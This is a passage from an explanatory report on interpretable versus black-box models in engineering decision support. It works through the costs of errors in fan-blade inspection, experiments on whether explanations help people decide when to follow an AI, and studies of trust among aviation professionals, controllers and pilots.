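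Rudin argues that readability made the grid predictions more accurate because it helped the engineers find errors in the data. Benchmarks cannot test this, since they give every method the same fixed table. But a company could use a readable model to clean its data and then train a black box on the result, so this benefit would not be a reason to deploy the readable model.

The accuracy disadvantage of readable models is harder to measure for engineering images because there are almost no fully readable models to compare. INSEAD Knowledge mentions image-based air cargo screening as a task where black boxes may perform better. The nearest alternative, a concept bottleneck model, is only partly readable and may also lose accuracy.

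### What a small difference costs

An average score counts all errors equally, but a missed crack and an unnecessary test have very different consequences. Suppose a shop inspects 10,000 blades, ten of which are cracked. Each false alarm leads to a $500 ultrasonic test. The shop can use a readable tool, a black box, or no tool, which means passing every blade. The last two columns show the total cost of errors if each missed crack costs $5 million and if each costs $5,000.

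| | Missed cracks | False alarms | Accuracy | Cost at $5 million per miss | Cost at $5,000 per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 10 | 0 | 99.90% | $50,000,000 | $50,000 |
| Readable tool | 3 | 100 | 98.97% | $15,050,000 | $65,000 |
| Black box | 1 | 200 | 97.99% | $5,100,000 | $105,000 |

The black box has the lowest accuracy, yet it is by far the cheapest choice if a missed crack costs $5 million. At $5,000 per missed crack, the cost ranking is reversed. That figure is far too low for a fan blade but reasonable for a small pump with a spare beside it, where the owner may do best to wait for it to break. Compared with the other tool, the black box finds two more cracks but raises 100 more false alarms, so it is worth using if a missed crack costs more than $25,000.

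This is also a problem for the Rashomon argument. If "about equally good" means an error rate within one percentage point of the best, then a model that passes every blade belongs in the Rashomon set, and a simple model found in the set could be just as useless. An engineer has to define the set by the errors that matter, for example by requiring a model to find nearly all the cracks. Far fewer models may then qualify.

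The shop might make the readable tool safer by lowering the score at which it raises an alarm. If the tool then missed only one crack but gave 400 false alarms, its errors would cost $5.2 million, compared with $5.1 million for the black box. The shop would be paying $100,000 for readability, or $10 a blade, without missing more cracks than it would with the black box. Many managers would accept that. But if the tool can't distinguish a cracked blade from some of the sound ones, the shop can catch that crack only by setting the threshold low enough to test all of them.

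Ten cracked blades are too few to show which tool misses fewer cracks. A benchmark score is not enough either, because two models with the same AUC can differ greatly at the threshold the shop will use.

### Which data have a trade-off

For noisy tables with meaningful columns, such as outage records and many maintenance histories, readable models usually lose little accuracy and sometimes none. A company that chooses a black box for such data should be able to show what it gains. Readable models do lose accuracy on images, and they can lose a lot on raw signals and on precise physical measurements whose effects interact. On tables in general, the gap has grown since foundation models arrived.

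It is largely unknown whether readable models are less accurate at predicting rare failures under changing conditions. Much of the advice that high-stakes engineering needs consists of such predictions. TabArena divides each table at random into training and test cases, so the two sets are alike, and Erickson and colleagues leave data that change over time for later versions. An engineer has to train a model on last year's equipment and predict failures in next year's. A simpler model might predict better after conditions change because it has learned fewer accidental patterns, or worse because it has left out something that now matters.

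A company can check whether a readable model is less accurate for its own equipment by training both kinds of model on older records and testing them on newer ones. It should compare how many failures each model misses at the number of false alarms it can tolerate. The extra computing takes little time. In TabArena, EBM with default settings typically took about five seconds to train per thousand rows. Recording enough failures for a reliable comparison will usually take much longer.

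## Do explanations help people decide when to follow the system?

Benchmarks such as TabArena score a model on its own, but what matters in decision support is the accuracy of the person who acts on the model's answer. An explanation could raise that person's accuracy without changing the model, or lower it by making wrong answers more convincing.

### Scoring the person and the tool together

Suppose a tool classes each part as sound or faulty, and an inspector makes the final decision. With only two possible answers, overruling a wrong verdict always gives the right one. The inspector's accuracy with the tool is therefore

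team accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × q

Here a is the share of the tool's verdicts that are right, r is the share of right verdicts that the inspector follows, and q is the share of wrong verdicts that the inspector overrules. A low r means underreliance and a low q means overreliance.

An inspector who follows every verdict has r = 1 and q = 0, so the team is exactly as accurate as the tool. To do better than the tool, the inspector has to gain more by overruling wrong verdicts than they lose by overruling right ones:

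q / (1 − r) > a / (1 − a)

If the tool is right 95 percent of the time, it gives 19 right verdicts for every wrong one. An inspector who overrules 2 percent of the right verdicts therefore has to overrule more than 38 percent of the wrong ones to be more accurate than the tool. An inspector who overrules 6 percent of the right verdicts will be less accurate than the tool, even if they also overrule every wrong one.

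The formula also shows why a rise in team accuracy is weak evidence that an explanation was informative. Suppose a merely persuasive explanation leads the inspector to follow an extra 10 percent of all verdicts, right or wrong. With a = 0.95, team accuracy gains 9.5 points from the right verdicts and loses 0.5 points from the wrong ones, a net gain of 9 points, although the inspector is no better at spotting errors. A better sign is an increase in the gap between how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice, r − (1 − q), because an informative explanation widens this gap while a merely persuasive one leaves it unchanged.

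### Circuit boards at a Siemens factory

The best engineering evidence in favour of explanations comes from a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 48 workers there to each inspect images of 200 circuit boards within 35 minutes. The workers had nearly 14 years of experience on average. Of the boards, 28 had a defect, such as a missing component.

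Every worker saw an AI quality score between 0 and 100, where a score below 90 suggested a defect, and a picture of a faultless board for comparison. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap showing where the suspected defect was. Both groups saw the same scores.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Defective boards found | 82.0% | 93.0% |
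| Right advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong advice overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Typical time per board | 5.0 seconds | 4.9 seconds |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good boards passed and the share of defective boards rejected. A worker who passed every board would score only 50 percent.

To see what these figures would mean for a tool that is right 95 percent of the time, put them into the formula:

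score only: 0.95 × 0.935 + 0.05 × 0.864 = 93.1 percent

score and heatmap: 0.95 × 0.986 + 0.05 × 0.969 = 98.5 percent

The workers would be more accurate than the tool alone if they had heatmaps, but less accurate without them. Of the 5.4 points gained, 4.8 come from following right advice more often and only about half a point from catching more errors. The heatmap mainly stopped experienced workers from rejecting good advice, whereas people usually defend explanations as a way to catch a machine's mistakes.

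The AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6 percent, and 73 percent of the workers with heatmaps beat it. On average, these workers found almost the same share of the defects as the AI alone (93.0 against 92.9 percent), but they were better at recognizing good boards.

Judging by its reported scores, the AI was wrong on only about five of the 200 boards, so the figures for wrong advice might have been different with another five. Senoner and colleagues acknowledge that defects were also much more common than in normal production. A worker who expects a defect on one board in seven will probably look harder than an inspector who sees one cracked blade in a thousand.

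### Radiologists who deferred more to wrong advice

Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment with 113 radiologists in the United States, who each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps again improved balanced accuracy, from 79.1 to 83.8 percent. Radiologists with heatmaps followed 82.1 percent of the correct predictions, compared with 72.4 percent for those without. But they overruled only 50.8 percent of the wrong predictions, compared with 57.7 percent.

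The gap between how often people followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice therefore widened only from 30 points to 33. In the factory, it had widened from 80 to 96. The heatmaps made the radiologists more willing to follow the AI in general, but only slightly better at judging when to follow it.

Whether the heatmap helps overall depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The AI was right on about 45 of the 50 X-rays (a = 0.9). At that accuracy, the radiologists gained 8.7 points by following more right advice and lost 0.7 points by following more wrong advice. If following wrong advice does more than about 13 times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the heatmap does more harm than good. Following wrong advice could easily be that harmful in an overhaul shop when the tool passes a cracked blade.

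In this experiment, the extra deference did not reduce the number of lesions the radiologists found. They detected 90.4 percent with or without heatmaps, while the AI alone detected 71.4 percent. The radiologists were cautious from the start, and the heatmaps mostly led them to raise fewer false alarms.

### Does a heatmap explain, or only point?

A heatmap could help by showing a person what the AI based its verdict on, or simply by showing where to look, as an arrow drawn by a colleague would.

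Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) describe two experiments in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*. In each, 30 people, mostly students, looked for faulty bars in pictures of chocolate moulds. Each mould held 81 bars, and participants had five seconds to decide. A message first told them whether the AI had classed the mould as faulty. In half the trials, a red box also marked the supposed fault. The researchers used no real AI but wrote the verdicts and placed the boxes themselves, which let them control exactly how the system went wrong.

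The second experiment used only hairline fractures, which were the hardest fault to see. People made these errors:

| What the simulated AI did | Errors without boxes | Errors with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a real fault, with the box on it | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Reported a real fault, with the box elsewhere | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Missed a fault, so no box appeared | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Reported a fault in a good mould | 9.5% | 6.7% |
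| Passed a good mould | 2.8% | 2.2% |

The differences are statistically significant only where the mould had a fault and the AI reported it. In those cases, errors nearly disappeared when the box was well placed and almost doubled when it was misplaced. Misplaced boxes led to more errors because people looked in the box, found nothing, and decided that the mould was fine. Eye tracking showed that they spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould instead of 2.6, and looked at the real fault in 54 percent of trials instead of 75.

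In those trials the AI's verdict was right but its explanation was wrong, and the bad explanation caused people to reject good advice, which is underreliance. Many discussions of unfaithful heatmaps cover only the opposite error, overreliance.

Even so, the boxes reduced total errors from 24.3 to 12.5 percent. Assuming people kept using them in the same way, the boxes would do more harm than good on faulty moulds only if more than about 55 percent of the boxes were in the wrong place.

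These experiments involved no neural network, so the boxes could not have explained a network's output. Pointing alone can therefore produce gains at least as large as those at Siemens. The Siemens heatmaps may have worked in the same way, because they marked places where a board differed from a faultless one. When Senoner and colleagues gave the task to online workers with no factory experience, heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as the 7.7 points for the experts. If the benefit came from comparing the AI's reasoning with expert knowledge, the difference between the groups would probably be larger. But neither group included people who saw a plain marker instead of a heatmap, so the experiment cannot show whether a marker would have helped as much.

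Müller and colleagues separate finding a suspicious spot from deciding what it is, a distinction that matters when someone wants to apply the factory result elsewhere. Once a heatmap points to an empty socket, the worker can confirm the defect in a second by looking at the reference picture. Defects in chocolate moulds are also easy to identify but hard to find. The faint bright spot on a fan blade is hard to identify, so pointing at it helps little and may make the inspector more suspicious of it for no good reason. Lung lesions also require this kind of judgement, which may be why heatmaps helped the radiologists less.

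Research on visual markers goes back about three decades and includes studies of experts. Müller and colleagues cite a mammography study in which readers concluded that a patient had no cancer after seeing computer marks on healthy tissue, although the image had cancer elsewhere. They also cite work on X-ray images in which a full circle around a suspected tumour helped people find tumours inside it more than a broken circle did, but made them worse at finding tumours outside it.

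### Concepts that users can correct

A concept bottleneck model lists named features, which the user may be able to correct, as well as giving a location. Bogani and colleagues tested whether this improves decisions in two online studies with 705 lay people. One group judged whether emails were fraudulent, and the other told two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items, and the model got eight of them right. Participants did not find out during the task whether their answers were correct.

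| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Verdict only | 81% | 79% |
| Verdict and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Verdict and six concepts, with controls to change them | 83% | 83% |

The concepts did not significantly improve overall accuracy in either study, compared with the verdict alone. They did help on the emails the model got wrong, where people who could see the concepts judged 68 percent correctly, compared with 55 percent for people who saw only the verdict. But because the model was wrong on one email in five, this 13-point improvement added only 2.6 points to overall accuracy. Experiments with accurate models can therefore miss a real improvement in how well people catch errors.

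About a third of the people with controls never used them (36 percent in the email study and 35 percent in the sparrow study). When Bogani and colleagues excluded these people from the sparrow study, accuracy among the rest was 86 percent, significantly higher than with the verdict alone. The people who used the controls may have been more motivated, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the whole difference, because the same exclusion made no difference in the email study.

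They conclude that these models help when people find the task difficult, can easily recognise the concepts, and use the controls. Anyone can see whether a sparrow has a striped chest, but people can disagree about whether an email has an "operational tone". Blade inspection is difficult, but inspectors may not be able to recognise a "paint flaw" easily.

The experiments so far are easier to compare by the gap between how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. Each cell gives the figure without the explanation, then with it.

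| Participants and explanation | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overruled | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, heatmap | 94% → 99% | 86% → 97% | 80 → 96 |
| Radiologists, heatmap | 72% → 82% | 58% → 51% | 30 → 33 |
| Mostly students, box on chocolate mould | 76% → 91% | 74% → 71% | 50 → 63 |
| Lay people, concepts for emails | 88% → 87% | 55% → 68% | 43 → 55 |
| Lay people, concepts and controls for sparrows | 85% → 89% | 55% → 60% | 40 → 49 |

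Some of the percentages for the chocolate, email and sparrow tasks are approximate because they are derived from reported error rates. The gap widened least for the radiologists, who probably had the hardest explanation to check, but the tasks differ too much to say that this was the cause.

### Why earlier experiments found little benefit

Around 2020, several experiments cast doubt on whether explanations improve decisions. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) asked 300 lay people to predict either someone's income bracket or whether a defendant would reoffend. Some had no advice, some received the AI's prediction, and others received the prediction with a short rule that explained it. The prediction improved accuracy on incomes but not on reoffending, and adding the rule produced no significant further improvement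 on either task. Of the 200 people who had AI advice, only 14 were more accurate than the AI.

Other researchers had reported benefits from explanations, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in those studies had been much better than the people. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 percent of the time, the AI 87 percent, and the two together 75 percent. Explanations may have brought people closer to the AI's level, but the AI was still more accurate on its own.

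Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They had 1,626 lay people judge beer reviews, book reviews and logic questions from a law school admission test. People with AI advice outperformed both the AI and people working alone, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes. Explanations brought no significant improvement over showing only how confident the AI was. They tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. In one beer review, the explanation highlighted a positive opening sentence, and a reader who stopped there would have missed the negative ending. The misplaced boxes in the chocolate experiment did the same kind of harm.

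In a 2022 meta-analysis, Max Schemmer and colleagues found no effect of explanations on performance compared with giving people the AI's prediction alone. *Explain To Decide* (2023) reports that their analysis covered 44 studies from nine papers and that explanations worked better for text than for tables.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

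The result did depend on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to overrule advice. In one set of experiments, the AI was 73 percent accurate both on bird pictures and on fake hotel reviews. People alone scored 81 percent on the bird pictures, and with the AI they reached 90 percent. On the hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 percent and reached only 69 percent with the AI. An explanation cannot easily make up for a lack of knowledge about the task, because people need that knowledge to judge the explanation.

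### What has changed since

The newest analysis is more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and summarise 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (by 0.35). This time, studies where the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people working alone.

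This does not contradict Bansal and colleagues. If the AI is better than the people using it, anything that makes them follow it more, even blindly, will increase their advantage over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues also call this part of the analysis exploratory, because studies with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. The papers cover many kinds of work with generative AI, and the analysis excluded simple predictive models, so it provides little evidence about a tool that scores blade images.

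*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. It found that a typical participant made about 30 decisions in a single session, with no practice and without learning which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included feedback. People who received explanations but no feedback did worse with the AI than the better of the human or the AI alone, by 0.31. Those who received both tended to do better than that benchmark, by 0.3.

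The estimate for explanations with feedback comes from only 24 results, and its margin of error includes zero. None of the studies compared feedback with no feedback directly, so something else about those studies may have produced the difference. In one counterexample, Alufaisan and colleagues told people after every decision whether they had been right, and explanations still made no significant difference. Berger and colleagues themselves call for experiments that vary feedback.

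If they are right, the early results were too pessimistic about people who can learn from their mistakes. But many engineers may get as little feedback as the inspector who passed the United Airlines blade in 2015, so the experiments without feedback may be more realistic for them.

### When explanations increase overreliance

People are most at risk of relying too much on an explanation when checking it takes about as much work as doing the task. They can then either repeat the whole job or take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is reliable. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, describes a theory by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people weigh the effort of checking against the likely benefit. If checking an explanation properly takes 30 seconds, finding each error takes an average of ten minutes when the AI is wrong once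 in 20 cases, and more than eight hours when it is wrong once in 1,000. A user may have good reason to stop checking, but will then miss the errors that do occur.

Many people hardly read explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked lay people to predict which university students would drop out, and hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one of the AI's explanations. Of the people who were shown that explanation and had passed an ordinary attention test, 87 percent did not follow the instruction. The researchers admit that they hid it too well. The AI also agreed with each person's first choice in that case, so people had little reason to read further. In general, people took about half as long over their final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. An explanation is therefore unlikely to help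 when the person and the AI make the same mistake.

Fluent written reasons can add to the problem. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) studied the screening of entries to an MIT Solve competition. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 non-experts assessed 48 health proposals. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each proposal, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that people deferred to the AI more when they saw its reasons than when they saw only its recommendation, particularly when it advised rejection.

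In a blade shop, a well-written explanation is most dangerous when it supports passing a cracked blade. The MIT Solve result suggests that reasons to accept have less effect than reasons to reject, but judging business proposals is too different from judging cracks for that result to be relied on here.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

The best-known remedy is to make people record their own decision before they see the AI's advice. This prevents them from simply agreeing and draws attention to the cases where they and the AI differ.

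The evidence on having people decide before they see the system's advice is mixed. Spillner and colleagues cite a large 2019 study by Green and Chen in which deciding first made people working with an algorithm more accurate. They also cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues that tested several ways of forcing people to think, including deciding first. These methods reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people liked them less. Kornowicz adds that performance was no better with them than with ordinary explanations.

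A measure that reduces overreliance can leave accuracy unchanged because it may also make people reject good advice. Suppose the AI is right 75 percent of the time. If people overrule another 10 percent of its wrong advice, team accuracy rises by 2.5 points, but if they also overrule another 4 percent of its right advice, they lose 3 points, which slightly more than cancels the gain. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found this pattern in 2022 among veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right.

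In the study by Spillner and colleagues, everyone included in the analysis made their own decision before seeing the AI's advice. They were right 65.5 percent of the time before the advice and 72.3 percent after it. The AI was right about 73 percent of the time, so people improved but did no better than the AI.

Having inspectors decide before they see the tool's advice may be worthwhile even if average accuracy stays the same, because some extra underreliance does the shop much less harm than a missed crack. These first decisions would also give the shop a record of how well inspectors perform without the tool, which it could not otherwise get once everyone was using it.

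### Other remedies

Another approach is to withhold the recommendation and give evidence for and against each answer. Kornowicz tested this with 375 lay people, who estimated whether others earned more than the median income. Those who could open the evidence with a button performed no better than people without AI, and only 63 percent of them opened all of it. In a similar experiment in 2024, Le and colleagues found that the approach led to better decisions, so the result may depend on the task or on how clearly the system presents the evidence.

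Bansal and colleagues tried showing reasons for both answers only when the AI was unsure. They saw signs that this moved people's reliance in the right direction, but team accuracy did not significantly improve. Ma and colleagues went further and showed the recommendation only when the AI was more likely to be right. Kornowicz reports that this reduced overreliance. The approach requires a system that can detect when it is likely to be wrong, which is hardest outside its operating domain.

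Explanations could also leave out what the user already knows. The Epistemic Decisions Lab (2026) has developed a version of SHAP, a method that divides credit for a prediction among its inputs, to highlight information that adds to what the person knows. An engineer who has already allowed for a transformer's age would then see the hydrogen reading first.

Most of these remedies come from experiments with lay people who worked for less than an hour and had little to lose. Experts may be better at judging an explanation because they know more about the task, but the radiologists' results show that expertise does not prevent overreliance. None of the experiments followed engineers through months of using a system that was almost always correct, when they would be most tempted to stop checking its advice.

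Feedback is the remedy an overhaul shop could most easily add. In airport security, software already inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners whether they spotted them. A shop could do the same with images of blades known to be cracked, including some that the tool wrongly passes, and tell inspectors the answer immediately. Inspectors might then learn which explanations go with wrong verdicts, but only for the kinds of error in the shop's collection.

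## What makes engineers and operators trust a system, and stop trusting it?

Inspectors in an overhaul shop, unlike participants in an experiment, can ignore a tool or work around it, and managers can refuse to buy it. Those choices depend partly on trust, which is harder to measure than accuracy.

### Measuring an attitude

Researchers often measure trust with a questionnaire. In a widely used one, which Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues published in 2000, people rate twelve statements, such as "The system is dependable", from 1 to 7. The answers measure what Raees and Papangelis call perceived trust. Researchers can also measure demonstrated trust by watching whether people follow the system's advice. Neither measure shows whether people follow the right advice. Someone may rate a system highly mainly because it agrees with them.

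A high rate of agreement can mislead too. Suppose an inspector judges 100 blades, sees the tool's verdict on each, and then makes a final decision. The two agree from the start on 80 blades, so only the other 20 show how the inspector uses the advice. On those 20, the tool is right 12 times and the inspector 8 times. The inspector switches to the tool's verdict in 9 of the 12 cases where it is right, and in 6 of the 8 where it is wrong. They end up agreeing on 95 percent of the blades, and the inspector would probably report high trust. But the inspector switches in 75 percent of disagreements whether the tool is right or wrong, and so cannot tell good advice from bad.

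Some researchers therefore report two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice, here 9 in 12. Relative self-reliance is how often people who start out right resist wrong advice, here 2 in 8. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, of which ten used the first measure and nine the second. Twenty of the experiments tested novices, so even the better measures have produced little evidence about engineers.

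### A weak link between explanation and trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies to test whether people trust AI more when it is more explainable. The average correlation was 0.196, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so explainability accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in trust. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 56 percent of people whose system is more explainable than average also trust it more than average, compared with 50 percent if there were no relationship. Atf and Lewis call this correlation moderate in their abstract, but on the scale they use, anything from 0.1 to 0.3 is weak.

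The studies' results also differed a great deal, and about 78 percent of that variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. The figures imply that the true correlation in a new study could be anywhere from about zero to almost 0.4.

A correlation does not show that the explanations caused the trust. Sixty of the studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, and someone who likes a system may rate it highly for both clarity and trustworthiness.

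A correlation between explanations and trust does not show that the system deserved the trust. Suppose a shop adds explanations to two tools, one good and one bad. Informative explanations should raise trust in the good tool and lower it in the bad one, so the average effect could be zero. Explanations that are merely persuasive would raise trust in both tools and produce a strong positive correlation. A weak average effect could therefore mean that the explanations do nothing or that they work very well. Atf and Lewis advise designers to focus on making the system trustworthy, which designers can control, even if users do not trust it immediately.

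### What aviation professionals object to

*Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports the answers of 231 aviation professionals to an EASA survey that closed in January 2024. They rated eight hypothetical uses of AI from 1 to 7 for trust, acceptance and comfort. Trust had the lowest average, at 4.28, compared with 4.34 for acceptance and 4.58 for comfort. An EASA press release (2025) gave the professionals' "acceptance" of AI as 4.4, but that figure is the average of all three ratings. Of the 231 respondents, 171 (74 percent) rejected at least one of the uses.

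One scenario closely resembles blade inspection. A drone scans an aircraft made of a new material that existing methods cannot assess. The AI marks the structure green, amber or red, and a maintenance expert has to sign that the aircraft is airworthy. Of those who answered, 48 percent had at least a little trust that the result was sound enough to decide on, and 33 percent leaned towards distrust. People who would not accept the system explained why, and Berlenga sorted their answers into 283 comments:

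| Subject | Comments |
|---|---|
| Effects on people, such as accountability and threats to jobs | 105 |
| The AI system, such as its performance and human oversight of it | 94 |
| Explainability | 39 |
| Testing | 25 |
| Safety | 13 |
| Rejection of AI | 7 |

Only 14 percent of the comments were about explainability. Many objectors did not want to sign for a check they had not made. One was willing to certify that the automated check had taken place, but not that its result was right. In a different scenario, 39 percent of answers named the organisation that deploys the AI as accountable, and only 6 percent named the person using it. Under EASA's guidance, by contrast, responsibility does not change when AI assists a person who makes the final decision.

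The categories overlap, since a good explanation might make an expert more willing to sign. The respondents were volunteers judging systems they had only read about, and three quarters of them worked directly with AI. Their answers show what people want before they trust a new tool, which may differ from what keeps them trusting it after a year of use.

In *Decision factors for the selection of AI-based decision support systems*, Heinrich, Janiesch and colleagues (2025) asked participants to choose a system that predicts how many more flights an aircraft engine can make before it fails. Participants compared the importance of performance, effort and transparency two at a time. The average weights were 0.61 for performance, 0.21 for effort and 0.18 for transparency, so performance mattered about three times as much as either of the others. Experienced maintenance workers gave performance almost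 the same weight as novices did.

Even a small weight on transparency can affect the choice of system. A deep network had a typical error of 13.5 flights, while a more transparent method, which compares each engine with similar past ones, had a typical error of 14.2. On all three factors combined, the network scored 0.36 and the other method 0.34, so they were almost tied.

These figures are rough. Heinrich and colleagues recruited participants online in April 2020, and half finished in about six minutes or less. The article gives the final number of participants as 83 in one place and 120 in another. The participants also stated preferences about systems they would never have to use.

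### Controllers who already have a solution

Air traffic controllers have tested AI advice in more realistic conditions. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues ran simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed results from 32 of them. In each run, two aircraft were on course to pass too close, and an AI system advised turning one of them. The controller could accept the advice or change it.

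The researchers varied how much the screen showed. The simplest version had only a line for the new heading. The next added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, and the fullest also gave a written reason, including the AI's target distance between aircraft. The researchers expected controllers to respond better to the fuller versions, but transparency had no significant overall effect, and controllers tended to respond less well to those versions.

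Westin and colleagues suggest that the extra information helped controllers see that the AI's target distance differed from the one they preferred. Controllers whose usual distance was close to the AI's tended to respond equally well or better with the extra information, while the others generally responded less well. The groups had only seven or nine people each, and many of the differences were not significant, so the idea needs a larger test. If it is right, a display can work as intended and still lower acceptance, because it helps people notice advice they have reason to change.

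The researchers also tested whether controllers prefer advice that copies their own style. In the Swedish simulations, controllers agreed more with such advice than with at least one of the alternatives. In one Italian scenario, they preferred a model designed to find the best route regardless of their habits. Westin and colleagues conclude that personal advice is more acceptable, but their results are inconsistent. Most controllers also had no fixed style to copy, because they solved the same conflict differently on different occasions.

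An earlier project recorded 16 controllers' solutions, disguised them, and showed them back to the same controllers as a machine's advice. The controllers accepted this advice more often than other advice, but sometimes they rejected it. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn studied 14 controllers to find out why. They considered possible reasons including bias against machines and inconsistency, since a controller might solve the same problem differently on another day.

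### Pilots and a system that takes the controls

The F-16's collision avoidance system pulls the plane up when it is about to hit the ground. It is conventional automation, and it acts instead of advising. But pilots can switch it off, so it can save only those who trust it enough to leave it on. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots about what influenced their trust in the system for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*.

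Avoiding false alarms mattered most. The engineers had expected this, and had ranked avoiding a collision third among their aims, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. To find out when a pull-up by the system would annoy a pilot, they had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. If a pilot pulls up two seconds before the last possible moment, the system has two seconds in which it can act without seeming too early. The engineers called this margin the nuisance budget.

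Reliability came next. The engineers had designed the system so that it would have prevented up to 98 percent of past crashes of this kind, and the test pilots had seen it work. They also liked that it makes the same manoeuvre pilots learn in training. Two arrows on the display move toward each other as the system gets closer to acting, so the pilot can see a pull-up coming. The arrows are a kind of explanation, but they show only when the system will act, not how it calculates. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots could also use the arrows to fly closer to the ground than they otherwise would.

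Interviews reveal the reasons people give but can't measure how much each one contributes. Test pilots are also unusual users. However, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed Air Force F-16 pilots for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* and reported after the first year that Auto-GCAS was generally well received. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page credits the system with 12 saves involving 13 pilots.

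Explanation may matter more when a system gives advice in an unfamiliar situation. NASA's Emergency Landing Planner recommends runways to the crew of a damaged aircraft. In an early simulator study, many pilots preferred long runways even when shorter ones had better weather, and those who chose the long runways despite the worse odds tended to crash. Ho, Koltai and Johnson (2014), in *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust*, then showed 12 commercial pilots the planner's recommendations with three levels of explanation: basic facts about each runway, those facts plus a number for the risk, and all of that plus the reasons behind the number. The level of explanation influenced the pilots' trust.

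Sadler, Battiste and colleagues tested a related planner in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* and found that pilots trusted it more when it explained more. The pilots were also less likely to check its recommendations, which saves time but is dangerous when a recommendation is wrong.

The landing planner and the controllers' tool may have had different results because of what their users already knew. A controller who sees two aircraft converging can quickly think of a solution and compare it with the machine's. A pilot with a damaged wing and a storm ahead can't easily calculate the risk of each runway, so has less to compare the explanation with.

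### After a visible error

People can lose trust in a system quickly when they see it make a mistake. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this reaction algorithm aversion. In some of their experiments, participants forecast how well business students would do and chose whether their pay would depend on a person's forecasts or a statistical model's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, including some poor ones, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human forecaster.

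Later experiments suggest that algorithm aversion is mainly a reaction to errors rather than a general dislike of machines. In 2021 Benedikt Berger and colleagues found that people relied equally on human and algorithmic advisers they did not know. After seeing both make errors, people relied less on the algorithm than on the human, unless the algorithm visibly improved. Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported in 2019 that lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it. Professional forecasters gave such advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Engineers may be especially prone to algorithm aversion because they know their field and see the errors.

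In a 2018 paper, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Similarly, an engineer who can correct one input may be more willing to keep using a tool after it makes a mistake.

Explaining why a system makes mistakes can also restore trust, whether or not the system deserves it. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues showed in 2003 that people who had seen a decision aid make errors distrusted even a reliable aid, unless they learned why it might err. Those who learned this relied on the aid more, even when their trust was unwarranted. After a tool misses a crack, a vendor's plausible explanation could therefore reassure the inspectors without making the tool any less likely to miss another.

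### Twenty-two false alarms for every crack

False alarms are the errors inspectors will see most often. The black box in the earlier cost comparison found nine cracked blades and raised 200 false alarms, or about 22 for each crack it found. Someone who did not know this was normal could reasonably decide that the tool was broken.

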